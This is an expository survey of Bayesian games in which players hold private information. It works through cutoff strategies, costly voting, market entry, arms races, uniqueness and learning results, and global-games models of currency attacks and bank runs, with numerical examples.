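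The type has to enter the payoff in the right way. A private cost does, unlike a poker hand, because it lowers the gain from acting by the same amount whatever the other players do. The type can also be how much a player values the result, with the same cost for everyone. The gain from acting is then the value times the probability that the action makes a difference, minus the cost, and it rises with the value as long as that probability is positive.

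### Swapping types

Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, prove a stronger result for a coordination game. Two pedestrians meet face to face, and each steps left or right. A pedestrian of type $u$, a number between 0 and 1, gets $1-u$ if both step left, $u$ if both step right, and 0 if they bump into each other. The types are independent. If the other pedestrian steps left with probability $p$, the gain from stepping left instead of right is $(1-u)p - u(1-p) = p - u$, so the best response is to step left when $u$ is below $p$.

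Suppose a player uses a strategy that is not a cutoff strategy, and let $q$ be the probability that the player steps left. Let $x$ be the type such that a random type lies below $x$ with probability $q$. If exactly the types below $x$ step left instead, the probability of stepping left is still $q$, so the other pedestrian faces the same odds. But some low types have switched to left, and an equal mass of higher types has switched to right. Low types gain more from left than high types do, so the player's average payoff goes up.

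For example, let types be uniform, and suppose that a pedestrian steps left when $u$ is between 1/4 and 3/4. The cutoff strategy with the same overall probability of stepping left is to step left when $u$ is below 1/2. Under the cutoff strategy, types below 1/4 switch to left, and types between 1/2 and 3/4 switch to right. Each group has probability 1/4, and their average types are 1/8 and 5/8, so the change raises the expected payoff by $\tfrac14\left(\tfrac58 - \tfrac18\right) = \tfrac18$. The probability $p$ cancels because it affects both groups equally, so the cutoff strategy is better by 1/8 against every strategy the other pedestrian might use.

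A player can therefore rule out every other kind of strategy without knowing how the opponent plays. The same calculation works for any payoff difference that equals the player's own type plus a term in the others' actions, provided the types are independent. It also works when pedestrians first exchange a nod or a glance. These signals change each pedestrian's beliefs about the other's type, but the two types remain independent given the signals, so a pedestrian uses a single cutoff after each pair of signals.

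### Costly voting

Anthony Downs observed in 1957 that one vote hardly ever decides a large election, while voting always takes some time. Ledyard (1984), in *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections*, and Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, modelled the decision to vote as a game among the voters. In Palfrey and Rosenthal's model, which they acknowledged owed a debt to Ledyard, each voter is uncertain about the others' preferences and voting costs.

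A simple version has two candidates and $N$ citizens. Each citizen is equally likely to prefer either candidate, independently of the rest, and gains 1 if the preferred candidate wins. Voting costs $c$, which is private, independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A coin toss settles ties. A citizen's vote matters if the other votes are tied, because it then wins the election, or if the preferred candidate is one vote behind, because it then forces a tie. In either case it raises the chance of victory by 1/2. If $q$ is the probability that one of these situations arises, the payoff difference between voting and staying at home is

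$$D(c) = \frac{q}{2} - c,$$

and citizens vote when their cost is below $q/2$.

The actions here are neither complements nor substitutes. If one more opponent votes, my vote becomes valuable if my candidate was one vote ahead, because the race is now tied, but worthless if my candidate was one vote behind, because the gap is now two. The cutoff result still holds.

With two citizens, a citizen's vote matters unless the other, who votes with probability $\tau$, votes for the same candidate, so $q = 1 - \tau/2$. The turnout rate equals the cutoff, so $\tau = \tfrac{q}{2} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\tau}{4}$, which gives $\tau = 2/5$. When a large number $M$ of other people vote, $q$ is close to $0.8/\sqrt{M}$. Since $M$ is about $N\tau$, the cutoff equation becomes $\tau = 0.4/\sqrt{N\tau}$, so the turnout rate is about $0.54/N^{1/3}$.

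| Citizens | Turnout | Expected votes | Chance that one vote matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 54 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.54% | 5,400 | 1.1% |

The number of votes still grows with the electorate in this example, because some citizens have costs very close to zero. If the lowest cost is 0.05 instead, nobody votes unless $0.4/\sqrt{M}$ is at least 0.05, so $M$ can be no more than about 64. A country of a hundred million people would cast about 64 votes. Palfrey and Rosenthal conclude that in a large electorate only people with negligible or negative net costs vote. People with negative net costs would rather vote than not even if their vote had no effect, perhaps out of duty. If 30% of citizens have negative net costs, turnout tends to 30% as the electorate grows.

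Private information is essential to this collapse. Suppose everybody knows that each candidate has exactly 500,000 supporters and that voting costs everyone 0.4. Then it is an equilibrium for all million to vote, because anyone who stays at home turns a tie into a defeat, which lowers their payoff by 1/2. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, had found equilibria with substantial turnout under complete information, even with high costs and a majority much larger than the minority. In one of them, turnout is about twice the size of the minority when the cost is nearly 37% of the reward. Equilibria like these depend on voters anticipating a close result, which nobody can count on once costs and preferences are private.

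Real turnout is far higher than the model predicts. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) cites turnout of around 52% to 62% in American presidential elections over the past 90 years. *Altruism and Voting* offers one explanation, based on concern for other voters and uncertainty about how the electorate as a whole will vote. For an altruist who thinks one candidate is better for everyone, the benefit of that candidate winning grows in proportion to the population. When the vote of the whole electorate is uncertain, the chance of casting a decisive vote falls only in inverse proportion to the number of votes, so the two effects can cancel.

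For instance, suppose that a candidate's true share of support is uniformly distributed between 40% and 60%. The chance that one vote matters is then about $5/M$. If a citizen puts a value $w$ on each fellow citizen's gain from the better candidate, the expected benefit of voting is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{5}{N\tau} \cdot wN = 2.5w/\tau$, in which $N$ cancels. With costs uniform between 0 and 1 and $w = 0.1$, half of the citizens vote in any large electorate. Preferences are now correlated through the common level of support, but a citizen's cost still gives no information about anyone else, so citizens still vote when their cost is below a cutoff.

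### Market entry

A firm considering entering a market usually has private information about its own costs. Models of entry often treat the firms' actions as substitutes, since each entrant takes customers from the others. Mason and Valentinyi (2003) point out that this can be wrong for a new market, where the first few entrants may help one another by making the product better known or the network more useful, until the market gets crowded.

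Take three firms with independent entry costs that are uniform between 0 and 2. Before paying this cost, a firm earns 1 if it enters alone, earns 2 if one other firm enters, and loses 1 in a price war if all three enter. If each rival enters with probability $p$, expected earnings are

$$(1-p)^2 + 4p(1-p) - p^2 = 1 + 2p - 4p^2.$$

A firm enters when its cost is below $1 + 2p - 4p^2$. This cutoff rises with $p$ until $p = 1/4$ and then falls. If all three firms use the same cutoff, each enters with probability equal to half the cutoff, so $2p = 1 + 2p - 4p^2$. This gives $p = 1/2$ and a cutoff of 1. The best response is a threshold strategy for every $p$, even though the strategic effect changes sign at $p = 1/4$.

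### An arms race

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström published a model of an arms race in 2004 in which private costs make mutual fear contagious. Two governments each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays its private cost $c$. It gains a small advantage $\mu$ if the other does not build, while a government that does not build loses $d$ if the other does. When the other builds with probability $p$, the payoff difference between building and not building is

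$$D(c) = \mu(1-p) + dp - c = \mu + (d-\mu)p - c.$$

The actions are complements if $d$ exceeds $\mu$, that is, if the danger of being the only one without weapons is greater than the advantage of being the only one with them.

Let $\mu = 0.05$ and $d = 1$, with costs uniform between 0 and 0.8. Governments with costs below 0.05 build whatever they expect the other to do. Since the other government is of this type with probability 1/16, governments with costs up to 0.109 also build. That raises the probability of building further, and the cutoff moves to 0.18, then 0.26, 0.36, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.79. At the next step it passes 0.8, and every type builds. This is the only equilibrium, although both governments would be better off if neither built.

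If costs run from 0 to 2 instead, the cutoff equation is $c^* = 0.05 + 0.475c^*$. The cutoff is then about 0.095, so a government builds with probability below 5%. Governments have the same fear, but too few of them have costs near each successive cutoff for it to spread.

Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which an arms race is certain even though types that always build are rare. They also showed that if the two sides can talk first and such types are rare enough, the game has an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

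### One equilibrium, three, or a continuum

Cutoffs simplify the search for equilibria, but they do not determine how many there are. In the lamp game with costs uniform between 0 and 2, the only equilibrium had both neighbours paying at costs below 2/3. Now let costs be uniform between 0 and $a$. If neither cutoff exceeds $a$, the two indifference equations are

$$x_1 = 1 - \frac{x_2}{a}, \qquad x_2 = 1 - \frac{x_1}{a}.$$

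Subtracting one from the other gives $x_1 - x_2 = (x_1 - x_2)/a$.

If $a$ is above 1, this can hold only when the cutoffs are equal, and in the only equilibrium each neighbour pays if their cost is below $a/(1+a)$.

If $a = 1$, both equations become $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so the neighbours can divide the probability of paying in any way. For example, both may pay half the time, or one may pay with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The game between Heller and Kuzmics's pedestrians also has many equilibria when their types are uniform. Each pedestrian's best cutoff equals the probability that the other steps left, which is the other's cutoff, so any common cutoff between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium.

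If $a$ is below 1, the equal cutoffs at $a/(1+a)$ are still an equilibrium, but there are two more, in which one neighbour always pays and the other never does. If neighbour 2 always pays, neighbour 1 should never pay. If neighbour 1 never pays, neighbour 2 should pay at any cost below 1, which covers every possible cost.

With $a = 1/2$, the equilibrium in which both neighbours use the same cutoff has a cutoff of 1/3. The lamp stays dark with probability 1/9, and each neighbour's average payoff is about 0.78. When one neighbour always pays, the lamp always works, and the average payoff is 0.75 for the payer and 1 for the other neighbour. The total payoff is higher, but each neighbour would rather be the one who does not pay.

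When $a$ is above 1, there are always types who would not mend the lamp even if they lived alone, so neither neighbour can rely completely on the other. This rules out equilibria in which one neighbour always mends the lamp, but it does not guarantee uniqueness. If costs are uniform between 0 and 0.5 with probability 0.9 and uniform between 1 and 2 with probability 0.1, there is an equilibrium with a common cutoff of about 0.36, but there are also two in which one neighbour's cutoff is 0.1 and the other's is 0.82. This happens because most costs lie close together, so a small change in one neighbour's cutoff has a large effect on the other's best cutoff.

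Contributions can also be complements. Beggs (2005), in *Learning in Bayesian Games with Binary Actions*, describes a project that goes ahead only if both players pay. A player should pay when their cost is below the probability that the other pays. If costs are uniform between 0 and $a$, the equilibria again change at $a=1$. When $a>1$, the only equilibrium is that nobody pays. When $a=1$, any common cutoff is an equilibrium. When $a<1$, the players either always pay or never do.

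A few people who enjoy contributing can change this outcome. If costs are uniform between −0.1 and 1.3, about 7% of types have negative costs and would contribute for the enjoyment alone. The equilibrium cutoff is then 0.25, so 25% of types contribute.

### When best responses contract

Mason and Valentinyi's 2007 theorem gives a general reason for the change at $a = 1$. Let $\varphi_1$ be the minimum rate at which a player's own type changes the payoff difference, and let $\varphi_2$ be the maximum rate at which the others' cutoffs change it. If $\varphi_2 < \varphi_1$, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is in monotone strategies.

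With two players and two actions, the proof is short. Suppose that player 2's cutoff moves by a distance $d$. Player 1's payoff difference then shifts by at most $\varphi_2 d$ at every type. Because the payoff difference rises with player 1's type at a rate of at least $\varphi_1$, player 1's best-reply cutoff, where the difference is zero, moves by at most $(\varphi_2/\varphi_1)d$, which is less than $d$. The same bound holds for player 2's reply to a change in player 1's cutoff.

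There cannot therefore be two different equilibria, because each player's cutoffs in the two would have to be closer together than the other player's, which is impossible. Repeated best replies also converge to an equilibrium, as they did in the lamp game. Every equilibrium uses thresholds, because the payoff difference rises with a player's own type whatever strategy the other player uses.

When types are independent, the two rates are easy to find. The rate $\varphi_1$ is the direct effect of the player's own type. The rate $\varphi_2$ is the most that the other's action can change the gain from acting, multiplied by the highest density of the other's type. In the lamp game, $\varphi_1 = 1$. The neighbour's payment lowers the gain by 1, from $1-c$ to $-c$, and the density of the neighbour's cost is $1/a$, so $\varphi_2 = 1/a$. Therefore $\varphi_2 < \varphi_1$ exactly when $a > 1$. The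 project that needs both payments has the same two rates as the lamp game, which is why its number of equilibria changes at the same value of $a$.

When $a$ is below 1, successive best replies move the cutoffs away from the equilibrium in which they are equal. With $a = 1/2$, both cutoffs are 1/3 in that equilibrium. If neighbour 2's cutoff is 0.35 instead, neighbour 1's best reply is 0.3, neighbour 2's reply to that is 0.4, and the next two replies are 0.2 and 0.6. A cutoff of 0.6 is above every possible cost, so neighbour 2 always pays and neighbour 1 stops paying.

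The theorem requires types to be spread out enough that few of them lie near any one cutoff. Mason and Valentinyi's 2003 paper gives a version for normally distributed types. In the game where a player who acts gets their type, plus 1 if the other acts and minus 1 if not, but now with independent types that have mean 0, their condition guarantees a unique equilibrium when the standard deviation is above about 0.80. With a standard deviation of 0.5, there are three common thresholds. Players act 50% of the time with a threshold of 0, 97% with one near −0.94, and 3% with one near 0.94. The next section gives a different argument, which shows that strongly correlated signals can also produce a unique equilibrium when types are close together.

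The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the arms race with costs between 0 and 0.8, the highest density is 1.25 and the other side's action changes the gain from building by 0.95, so $\varphi_2$ is about 1.19 and the condition fails. The equilibrium is still unique, because some types always build, which leads other types to build, and so on until everybody builds.

### Continuous actions

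Contraction arguments also work when players choose a quantity instead of one of two actions. Su and Xu (2026) prove a theorem in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, first circulated in November 2025. Its condition does not involve the distribution of types. Each player's payoff must be strongly concave in the player's own action, meaning that the marginal payoff, the gain from a little more of the action, falls at a rate of at least $\sigma_i$ as player $i$ does more. If a unit change in player $j$'s action shifts player $i$'s marginal payoff by at most $\tau_{ij}$, then player $i$'s best action moves by at most $\tau_{ij}/\sigma_i$.

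Su and Xu put these ratios into a matrix with zeros on the diagonal. The equilibrium exists and is unique if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1, which means the effects of a change die out as they pass from player to player.

With two players, the condition is that the product of the two ratios is below 1. In one of Su and Xu's examples, player 1 may react to a unit change by 2 units, but player 2 reacts by only 0.4. The product is 0.8, so there is one equilibrium even though player 1 overreacts. They show that an older uniqueness condition, based on the players' marginal payoffs taken together, fails in this example.

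Their other example has three firms that choose how much to produce. The price falls by $\beta$ for each unit of total output, and each firm's marginal cost rises by $k$ for each unit it makes. Each firm's two ratios add up to $2\beta/(2\beta + k)$, which is below 1 whenever $k$ is positive. If marginal cost is constant, so that $k = 0$, the sum is exactly 1 and the theorem does not apply. Mason and Valentinyi's theorem can still apply to such firms if their marginal costs are spread out enough. For independent costs with a lognormal distribution, their condition is

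$$1 > \frac{2\beta\, e^{s^2/2}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $s$ measures the spread. They write that some range of $s$ meets this condition for every positive $\beta$. However, the right-hand side is smallest at $s = 1$, where the condition requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.76.

Su and Xu's theorem does not cover two-action games because it requires each player's actions to form a convex set, so that any point between two actions is also an action. Allowing lotteries over the two actions would make the set convex, but a player's expected payoff is linear in the probability of acting, so $\sigma_i$ would be zero. A type near indifference can switch actions after a tiny change in the opponent's behaviour. In a two-action game, smoothness has to come from the spread of types instead of from concavity, as it does with continuous actions.

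Multiplying the ratios does carry over to two actions. Suppose neighbour 1's cost for the lamp is uniform between 0 and 0.8 and neighbour 2's is uniform between 0 and 2. Mason and Valentinyi's condition fails because the density of neighbour 1's cost is 1.25. But the product of the two densities is 0.625, so a change in one neighbour's cutoff still shrinks once both neighbours have replied to it. In the only equilibrium, neighbour 1 always pays and neighbour 2 never does.

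### Learning a cutoff

Players in such a game may not know the distribution of the others' types, let alone the solution. Beggs (2009), the published version of the 2005 paper, studies whether they could find the equilibrium cutoffs by trial and error. They play repeatedly, with new types drawn each round. After each round, a player knows their own type and the payoff each action would have given, but not what they would have received with another type.

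Each player keeps a current cutoff and adjusts it after every round. In the lamp game, suppose that a neighbour with a cutoff of 0.5 has a cost of 0.55, does not pay, and finds that the other did not pay either. Paying would have brought 0.45 more, so the neighbour raises the cutoff a little. If the cost had been 1.7, the result would say little about what to do at a cost of 0.5, so the neighbour ignores it. In symbols, player $i$'s cutoff after round $n$ becomes

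$$k_i(n+1) = k_i(n) - \frac{\alpha_n}{h_n}\, K\!\left(\frac{t_i(n) - k_i(n)}{h_n}\right)\Delta_i(n),$$

where $t_i(n)$ is the type in round $n$ and $\Delta_i(n)$ is how much more action 1 would have paid than action 0. The function $K$ gives more weight to types near the current cutoff. The number $h_n$ sets how near they must be, and $\alpha_n$ sets the size of the step. Both shrink over time, at rates that let the noise average out without freezing the cutoff in the wrong place.

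Beggs proves that this process converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 if the equilibrium is unique and the game is supermodular. With two players, supermodular means that a player gains more from acting when the other acts and when types are higher, and that a higher type for one player never makes a higher type for the other less likely. If a two-player supermodular game has several isolated equilibria, the process converges to one of them. Convergence in supermodular games with more than two players and several equilibria remains a conjecture.

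Beggs also proves convergence in potential games, in which one function of all the actions changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player switches. The lamp game is a potential game, and its function is the value of one working lamp minus the costs that the neighbours pay. The average of this function over types depends on the two cutoffs, and on average the learning rule moves the cutoffs in a direction that increases it.

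In the lamp game, the surface has a single peak at the equal cutoffs when $a$ is above 1. At $a = 1$ its height depends only on $x_1 + x_2$, so its top is a level ridge along the line where the cutoffs sum to 1. When $a$ is below 1, the equal cutoffs lie on a saddle, with a peak on either side where one neighbour always pays. Beggs finds it plausible that learning does not settle at such unstable points, but does not prove it. His theorems also assume that, for each action, some types prefer it whatever the other player does. In the lamp game, this would require some costs below 0 and some above 1.

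Learning is slow because only types near the cutoff are informative. The error in the cutoffs after $n$ rounds shrinks at best in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Convergence is slower still if types near the equilibrium cutoff are rare or if the stakes are small.

Beggs saw two difficulties in using the same method with three actions. A player might have one cutoff between the low and middle actions and another between the middle and high ones, and adjusting them separately could put them in the wrong order. The middle action might also never be worth playing against some of the opponent's strategies, and the player would then need a cutoff between the low and high actions instead. *Learning in monotone Bayesian games* (2015) extends the approach to any finite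 number of actions when types are single numbers and players switch between actions at a set of thresholds, and again proves convergence in supermodular and potential games.

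## Coordination with correlated signals: global games, 1993 to 2013

Mason and Valentinyi's theorem gives a unique equilibrium when types vary widely and a player's type reveals little about anyone else's. In a global game, players' types are nearly equal, and the equilibrium can still be unique. Mason and Valentinyi point out that their theorem needs neither strategic complements nor types with a dominant action, both of which global games usually assume.

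*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced global games. The payoffs are drawn at random from a known class of games, and each player observes the draw with some error. In most applications a single number, the state $\theta$, determines the payoffs, such as the health of a bank or the strength of a currency. A player's type is its signal of the state. Higher states favour the higher action, and at each extreme one action is best whatever the other players do.

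### Two investors

Two players each decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays $\theta$ if the other player invests too and $\theta - 1$ if not. If both knew $\theta$, they would invest when it was above 1 and stay out when it was below 0. In between, both investing and both staying out would be equilibria.

Now let player $i$ see only $x_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Assume also a flat prior, meaning that before the signals arrive every state is equally likely. A player with signal $x$ then expects the state to be $x$ on average, and thinks of the other's signal as normal with mean $x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. If the other player invests above a cutoff $k$, the payoff difference between investing and staying out is

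$$D(x) = x - \Phi\!\left(\frac{k-x}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The difference rises with $x$, so the best reply is also a cutoff. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call it $b(k)$ and use it to present van Damme and Carlsson's argument.

Let $\sigma = 0.1$. A player with a signal below 0 stays out and a player with a signal above 1 invests, whatever the other does. Each player can work this out about the other. The most encouraging opponent still possible is therefore one who invests at every signal above 0, and even against this opponent investing pays only above $b(0) = 0.148$. By the same reasoning, the most discouraging opponent still possible invests only above 1, and against this opponent investing pays above 0.852. These new bounds rule out more strategies, and so on:

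| Round | Nobody invests below | Everybody invests above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |

The bounds can converge only to a cutoff that is the best reply to itself. At such a cutoff, $x = k$, so $\Phi$ equals 1/2 and $k = 1/2$. The only strategy that survives is to invest when the signal is above 1/2.

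Smaller errors slow this process but do not change where it ends. Near 1/2, each round closes about 26% of the remaining gap when $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 3% when $\sigma = 0.01$. The result is often bad for the players, who would both gain by investing together at any state above 0. Suppose that $\sigma = 0.006$ and both players see a signal of 0.4. Each is 99% sure that the state is above 0.2, 99% sure that the other is 99% sure of this, and so on for ten levels. Neither player invests, although investing could be an equilibrium if it were common knowledge that the state was above 0.2.

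Elimination also deals with a difficulty that correlated types raised earlier. In this game the payoff difference crosses zero once against every monotone strategy, but not necessarily against others. With $\sigma = 0.1$, suppose the other player invests between 0 and 0.5 and above 1. The best reply is to invest between 0.15 and 0.5 and above 0.85, which is not a threshold strategy. The best reply to that is to invest between 0.26 and 0.5 and above 0.74. At the next step the lower band shrinks to between 0.39 and 0.5, and one step later it disappears, leaving the threshold strategy at 0.5. Because the actions are complements, the most encouraging and most discouraging opponent strategies left at any stage are threshold strategies, so single crossing against monotone strategies is enough to rule out every other equilibrium.

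### What a player at the cutoff believes

With a flat prior, a signal tells a player nothing about whether it is higher or lower than the others' signals. In a large population, a player at the common cutoff therefore treats the share of others above the cutoff as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Morris and Shin use this to solve any game in which a continuum of players have two actions and the same payoffs, and in which the actions are complements. If $\pi(l,\theta)$ is the gain from acting when a share $l$ of the others act, the cutoff $\theta^*$ satisfies

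$$\int_0^1 \pi(l,\theta^*)\,dl = 0.$$

For a large population of investors, $\pi = \theta + l - 1$, and the cutoff is again 1/2. With other priors, the formula holds in the limit as the errors shrink, because any smooth prior is nearly flat over the narrow range of states that remain likely after a precise signal. In later work with a co-author, Morris obtained the same rule without additive errors, for players who choose how closely to study the state, at a small cost.

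Two players with different payoffs have different beliefs at their cutoffs, but these beliefs are linked. Let $p_i(\theta)$ be the lowest probability of the other investing at which player $i$ is willing to invest. In a proof that Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, sets out in lecture notes, each player's cutoff must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{the other is above its cutoff}) = p_i .$$

Under a flat prior, the two probabilities on the left add up to 1, because one player is outranked exactly when the other is not. As the errors vanish, the two cutoffs therefore converge to the state at which $p_1(\theta) + p_2(\theta) = 1$.

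For example, suppose that investing alone gives player 1 a payoff of $\theta - 1$ and player 2 a payoff of $\theta - 2$. Then $p_1 = 1 - \theta$ and $p_2 = 1 - \theta/2$, and both cutoffs tend to 2/3. At these cutoffs, player 1 thinks the other invests with probability 1/3, and player 2 thinks so with probability 2/3. Harsanyi and Selten had already proposed the same dividing line for games without private information, under the name "risk dominance". When there are two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is, roughly, the one where players lose less if they are wrong about each other's action.

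### An attack on a regime

In 1998 Morris and Shin published a model of speculators who decide whether to attack a currency that a central bank has promised to hold at a fixed rate. In a simple version, attacking costs $c$ and pays 1 if it succeeds, and it succeeds if the share of speculators who attack is at least $\theta$. Staying out pays 0. If everybody knew $\theta$, there would be two equilibria for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, one in which all attack and one in which none do.

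Give the players independent normal errors and a flat prior, and suppose that they attack when their signal is below $x^*$. In state $\theta$ a share $\Phi((x^*-\theta)/\sigma)$ attacks. This share falls as the state rises, so the regime falls in every state up to a critical state $\theta^*$, at which

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x^*-\theta^*}{\sigma}\right) = \theta^*.$$

A player with the signal $x^*$ thinks of the state as normal with mean $x^*$, and so gives the attack a probability of success of

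$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^*-x^*}{\sigma}\right) = 1 - \theta^*.$$

This player must be indifferent, so the probability must equal the cost $c$. Therefore

$$\theta^* = 1 - c, \qquad x^* = 1 - c + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-c).$$

The critical state does not depend on how large the errors are. With $c = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the critical state is 0.7 and players attack at signals below about 0.75. In state 0.65, about 85% attack and the regime falls. In state 0.75, about 51% attack and it survives.

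In Morris and Shin's full model, the profit from a successful attack also depends on the state. If an attack needs a share $a(\theta)$ of the speculators, the critical state is where $1 - a(\theta)$ times the profit equals the cost. (Their 1998 paper misstated this condition, and Heinemann corrected it in 2000.)

The formula shows how a loan to a central bank can prevent an attack even when the loan is too small to defeat one. Suppose a loan raises the share of attackers needed from $\theta$ to $\theta + 0.1$, which lowers the critical state from 0.7 to 0.6. If signals are almost exact and the state is 0.65, everybody attacks without the loan and the currency falls. With the loan, nobody attacks, although an attack by everybody would still succeed.

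Collateral can make debt worth less to lenders. Morris and Shin consider a project that fails if the share of lenders who refuse to renew their loans exceeds $\theta/z$, where $\theta$ is the state. Renewing pays 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a lender who refuses gets collateral worth $\kappa$. Because collateral makes it safer to refuse, the project fails in states below $z\kappa$. If $z = 10$ and the state has a standard normal distribution, the debt is worth 0.50 without collateral and 0.24 with collateral of 0.1.

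Bank runs are harder to analyze because the actions are not always complements, meaning that running can become less attractive when more people run. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, suppose a bank promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws a deposit of 1 early, and no depositor needs the money early. If everybody runs, each gets 1 and somebody who waits gets 0. If only 80% run, each runner gets 1.25 and the others still get 0, so the advantage of running is larger. Goldstein and Pauzner proved that when the signal errors are uniform, there is only one equilibrium, and it has a cutoff. Morris and Shin showed that exactly one common cutoff is an equilibrium for a wider class of errors, in which a higher signal is relatively more likely in higher states. They did not know whether equilibria without cutoffs could also exist for those errors.

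### Public information brings back several equilibria

The argument for one equilibrium relies on players being unsure how their signals rank. A public signal, which everybody sees, weakens that uncertainty. In the regime attack, let the players share a prior that is normal with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\tau$, perhaps because of a published forecast. The two conditions for an equilibrium then combine into

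$$\frac{\sigma}{\tau^2}\,(\theta^* - y) - \Phi^{-1}(\theta^*) = \sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}\;\Phi^{-1}(c).$$

As $\tau$ grows, this reduces to $\theta^* = 1-c$. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ is at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 2.5, so the equation has one solution for every forecast exactly when $\sigma/\tau^2 \le \sqrt{2\pi}$. The largest private error that keeps the critical state unique is therefore proportional to the square of the public error. It is about 0.1 when the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.2, but only about 0.025 when that standard deviation is 0.1.

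Let $c = 0.5$, $y = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.15$. The public signal is less precise than each private signal, yet there are three critical states, at about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. In the equilibrium with the highest critical state, players attack at any signal below about 1.2. A player with a signal of 1.2 expects the state to be about 0.98, where an attack succeeds only if almost everybody joins. But the player also knows that the public signal pulls everybody's expectations towards 0.5, and thinks that about 95% of the others have lower signals and will attack. The player is therefore willing to attack too.

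Morris and Shin derive a similar condition for the investment game, and show that $\sigma^2/\tau^4$ also determines whether the equilibrium is unique for more general payoffs. Hellwig published a related analysis of the currency attack in 2002. Even when the equilibrium is unique, a public signal can change behaviour far more than its information would justify. In the investment game with $\sigma = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.2$ and $y = 0.5$, raising the public signal by 0.01 lowers the private signal at which a player invests by about 0.039. The change in the expected state accounts for only 0.0025 of this, and the rest comes from what each player expects the others to do. Morris and Shin suggest that this is why financial markets can react strongly, and rationally, to a central bank announcement with little news.

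### Similar signals and the number of cutoff equilibria

Public signals are an extreme case of similar information. *Similarity of Information in Games* studies smaller changes in similarity. It was motivated by the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which many people blamed on depositors reading the same Twitter posts. More correlated signals can make a large run harder to sustain.

In a simple numerical example, two depositors each receive a low, middle or high signal with equal probability. Low types always run, high types never do, and middle types run if they think the other will run with probability at least 0.6. If the signals are independent, there is an equilibrium in which middle types run, because the other depositor is low or middle with probability 2/3. Now suppose the probability that both signals are low rises by 1/15, the probabilities of (middle, high) and (high, middle) each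 rise by 1/30, and the probabilities of the four pairs with exactly one low signal each fall by 1/30. Each signal is still equally likely, and the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. But a middle type now thinks the other is high with probability 0.43 instead of 0.33. Even if middle types run, the other runs with probability only 0.57, so this is no longer an equilibrium.

The paper's measure of similarity therefore uses each type's own beliefs. Two players' signals become more similar if every type thinks it more likely that the other player has exactly the same signal, and less likely that the other player has any given different signal. In a standard class of two-action coordination games, this change never removes a symmetric pure equilibrium and can add new ones. A weaker measure counts signals as more similar if they are more likely to be close. In games with a common state, greater similarity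 in this sense preserves every symmetric equilibrium in cutoffs and can add others, so the highest participation in any of these equilibria cannot fall and the lowest cannot rise. In congestion games, where the actions are substitutes, greater similarity can remove symmetric equilibria but not add any.

This is consistent with the uniqueness result for global games. When signals are continuous, a player at the cutoff thinks any other player is equally likely to be on either side, however small the signal errors are. The 2026 paper has finitely many signals, so a player at the cutoff can expect some others to have exactly the same signal and act the same way.

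### Several cutoffs

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended limit uniqueness to many players and many ordered actions in 2003. In Oyama's statement of their assumptions, actions are complements, the lowest action is dominant in low enough states and the highest in high enough ones, payoffs are continuous in the state, and the gain from a higher action rises with the state at or above some fixed rate. The errors in players' signals are bounded and independent of the state. As these errors shrink to zero, all the strategies that survive iterated elimination of dominated strategies converge to one strategy for each player. This strategy is monotone and jumps at finitely many signals, so a set of cutoffs describes it, though some jumps may skip an action.

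The reason is easiest to see with two identical players and a flat prior. Suppose two different monotone strategies are equilibria, one with higher actions than the other. Consider the switch between actions for which their cutoff signals are furthest apart. Say the first strategy moves from action 1 to action 2 at 0.4 and the second at 0.6. A player must be indifferent between the two actions at 0.4 if both players use the first strategy, and at 0.6 if both use the second.

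Under a flat prior, a player's beliefs about how far away the other's signal lies are the same at 0.4 as at 0.6. No other gap is larger than 0.2, so relative to the player's own signal, the other's cutoffs are no further to the right in the second case than in the first. At 0.6 the player therefore expects the other to take actions at least as high as at 0.4, and also expects a higher state. The other's actions make action 2 at least as attractive relative to action 1 as at 0.4, and the higher state makes it strictly more attractive. The player cannot be indifferent between the two actions in both cases, so the two strategies must be the same.

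### One step at a time

The theorem does not give the cutoffs. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2009, revised 2013) shows that the equilibrium selected at a state depends only on the payoffs at that state and on the distribution of the errors. One can often find this equilibrium by solving a smaller game between each pair of neighbouring action levels. If every small game below some level selects its upper level, and every small game above it selects its lower level, the whole game selects that level. If a small game selects its lower level and one further up selects its upper level, the method gives no answer.

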